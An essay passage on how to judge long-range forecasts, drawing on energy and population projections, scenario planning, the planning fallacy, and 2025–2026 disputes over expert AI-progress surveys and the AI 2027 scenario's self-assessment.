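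Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern, in *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, came closer to isolating the model's own errors by adjusting 22 years of EIA projections for errors in the assumptions about GDP, oil prices and weather. After these adjustments, the projections tended to underestimate demand by an average of 2% a year over one to five years. Their study covers an earlier period and shorter forecasts than the table, so the two results don't conflict. Still, the underestimates are a reason not to assume that a model is sound just because its overestimates have a plausible explanation. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* gives another reason for caution. It found that small errors in forecasts of total energy use between 1982 and 2003 hid much larger errors for homes, businesses, industry and transport, which cancelled each other out.

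A shock seems to have mattered more for forecasts from the 1970s. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) describes a 2002 review by Craig and colleagues, who found that US energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of those forecasts, with one exception. The forecasters had not allowed for shocks such as the oil crises, which led people to use energy more efficiently. The crises ended long before 2000, but more efficient cars and buildings remained. An AI forecast could have the same problem if a short interruption permanently changed how developers work, and extending the forecast's deadline by the length of the interruption wouldn't correct for that.

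The EIA admits in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* that policy rarely stays the same for long, but says it needs a fixed baseline to show what a new policy would change. That is a good reason to publish such a projection, but not to treat it as an unconditional forecast.

The 2022 review describes the projections as what EIA believes "would happen" under its assumptions, while the 2026 review uses "could happen". A scorer can test the 2022 wording if the assumptions hold, but almost any outcome is consistent with the 2026 wording.

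### Population and other slow changes

World population is much easier to forecast than energy prices because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Kahn and Wiener forecast 6.4 billion people for 2000, only about 4% more than the actual figure of a little over 6.1 billion.

Catastrophes explain very little of that error. AIDS, the worst pandemic of the period, had killed perhaps 20 million people by 2000, less than a tenth of the shortfall of nearly 300 million. Most of the rest arose because birth rates fell faster than forecasters expected.

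United Nations projections from the same period also went wrong for reasons that no clause about catastrophes would cover. Kahn and Martel used them to predict that the population growth rate would peak between 1975 and 1985. Later UN figures put the peak in the 1960s, before Kahn and Martel wrote. Kahn and Martel also cited UN studies in which the population levelled off at between 10 and 16 billion. The UN's 2024 projection has it peaking at about 10.3 billion, near the bottom of that range.

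This record is a poor guide to AI forecasts, because a disaster that kills millions of people barely changes a world population of six billion, while one that closes a few chip factories could stop most AI training.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and 1997 forecasts about which borders would change. Some had 25-year horizons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

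They then tested how much the result depended on how history happened to unfold. When they scored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew. When they assumed a nuclear war had occurred, it disappeared. So even over 25 years, one event can determine whether expertise appears to help, and a judge who decides which near misses to count has a lot of influence over the result.

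### Scenarios as aids to thought

Scenario planners often say that nobody should score their work. Kahn and Martel called their projection a "heuristic device" for exploring trends and finding out where people disagreed, rather than a prediction.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, made the best-known case for this view in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). He argued that forecasts are often reasonably accurate while the world stays much the same, but fail at major turning points, when a company needs them most. He thought scenarios should instead change how managers understand their business. Before the 1973 oil crisis, his team had shown managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices.

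The team also examined a future in which oil stayed cheap and plentiful, and concluded that it would take three separate miracles: large new discoveries, producing countries willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no need for spare capacity. Listing everything that has to go right is a good way to test a no-shock forecast, because it may show that the "normal" future is improbable.

Wack has a point about scoring, because if a company considers four scenarios and prepares for a crisis that never comes, the exercise may still have been worthwhile, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But a planner who refuses to have scenarios scored can't also claim credit when one comes true, since with enough scenarios, one of them will probably look correct afterward.

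Readers also treat scenarios as forecasts, even when their writers don't intend them that way. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that energy scenarios influence governments and investors regardless of their accuracy. In one of its examples, planners misjudged how electricity demand depended on economic growth, and so predicted that demand would rise. The state-owned power company then promoted electric heating, which created the demand they had predicted. A scorer would count the forecast as correct even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

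A planner can keep most of the benefits of scenarios and still be accountable by giving each one a probability. Kahn and Martel came close to this when they wrote that they would be "much less surprised" if events followed their outline than if they didn't, which is a claim about probability but too vague to score.

### What scenarios do to probabilities

Assigning probabilities to scenarios creates another problem, because imagining a future in detail can make it seem more likely. Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by asking experts to work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, including ways Quebec might become independent. Afterwards, the experts tended to give higher probabilities to many of the outcomes. Only one outcome could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they often added up to much more. The effect was strongest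 among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

Experiments on planning suggest the opposite. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' realistic estimates averaged 34 days. On average, they expected to take 27 days if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took an average of 56 days, longer than their worst-case estimate.

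Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that people's realistic predictions were almost the same as their best-case ones. Writing out pessimistic scenarios hardly changed the realistic predictions. So people asked what will happen may describe what will happen if nothing goes wrong. Some AI survey answers that look like unconditional forecasts could therefore assume no shocks, even if the question doesn't ask respondents to.

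These findings suggest that a forecaster may underestimate shocks if she never thinks about them, but overestimate them if she writes a vivid story about each kind of war, pandemic and depression. One way to limit both errors is to estimate the overall chance of a shock from past frequencies before considering the separate kinds. If the separate estimates imply a much higher total, she should find out why before publishing either figure.

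### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about three scenarios for 2030. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and a 28% chance to slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, not how probable each scenario was.

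Yarrow (2025) criticised this in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The expected share of votes and the probability of an outcome can differ greatly. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 0.2 chance that 95% will choose it and a 0.8 chance that 5% will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives "rapid" no chance of a majority and the second gives it a 0.2 chance.

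One of the report's authors replied that asking people to predict the panel's judgment gives them an incentive to be accurate when a question has no objective answer, as in reciprocal scoring. That justifies asking the question, but not how the report originally described the results. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One panelist who had called the result a probability in an online discussion admitted that he had misread it, so others may have misread it too.

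Yarrow also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The question offered no slower option. The author replied that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. This is a fair defence of the instructions, but the three options may still have influenced people's answers. Measuring that effect would require a second version of the question with a slower option.

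The scenarios described what AI would be capable of, so a law that only stopped people from using it shouldn't affect the answer. But the question did not exclude shocks to AI development. If a war stopped AI research in 2028, most panelists would presumably choose "slow", as they would if the research had turned out to be hard. The institute can therefore score the forecasts without deciding whether a shock occurred, but the votes won't show why progress was slow.

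### The record of AI forecasts so far

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing its predictions with measurements. In August 2026 it estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, progress the scenario expected in 12 months takes 13 to 17 months. The project calculated that AI would automate coding by mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

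The grade depends on which measurements the project includes and how it combines them. The project left out some older predictions about tests and computing power, and its authors were judging their own work. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, so part of the apparent shortfall comes from an error in the original starting estimate.

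The scenario did worse on politics. Its section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened. For mid-2026, it described China's government combining the country's AI efforts and making it a priority to acquire computing power, but the project saw no sign of this. The scenario was most wrong about how important the public would consider AI. This is only one scenario, but it supports the project's decision to forecast technical progress separately from government reactions.

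The best candidate for a shock that made progress slower than in *AI 2027* is the US export-control order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. The scenario had been public for about 16 months by August, so even a complete 19-day halt in AI progress, which the order clearly didn't cause, would have reduced the average pace by only about 4%. The forecasters could have blamed the rest of the shortfall on the many small delays that kept progress from being "as fast as is technically feasible". To their credit, they mostly treated it as a reason to adjust their forecasts.

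Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

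Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by the end of 2026. By September the best score was 94%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected 75% by 2030.

A no-shock clause can't excuse underestimates of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 0.2 chance of being reached by mid-2026 if no shock occurred, and developers reached it in time. If there was no shock, she gets a Brier score of 0.64. If a shock slowed AI down, the scorer would cancel her score, but her view of AI would look even worse, because developers reached the milestone despite the shock.

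The exception is a shock that speeds up AI, such as a war that leads to a crash programme, but nothing like that happened in the period Todd reviewed. The surge in AI investment shouldn't excuse a forecast that was too cautious, because investment is one of the main things a forecast of AI progress has to get right, and a boom shouldn't count as a shock if a fall doesn't.

Some of the predictions were unconditional, meaning that they allowed for shocks. The forecasters who made them have a better excuse for underestimating progress, because unconditional forecasts should look a little too low after a calm period. If the risk of a shock is 1% a month, the chance of avoiding one for 18 months is 0.99^18, or about 0.83. Someone who gave a milestone a 0.90 chance without a shock, and no chance with one, should therefore have published about 0.75. Allowing for shocks could explain small differences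 between forecasters, but not why so many people expected AI to take years longer than it did.
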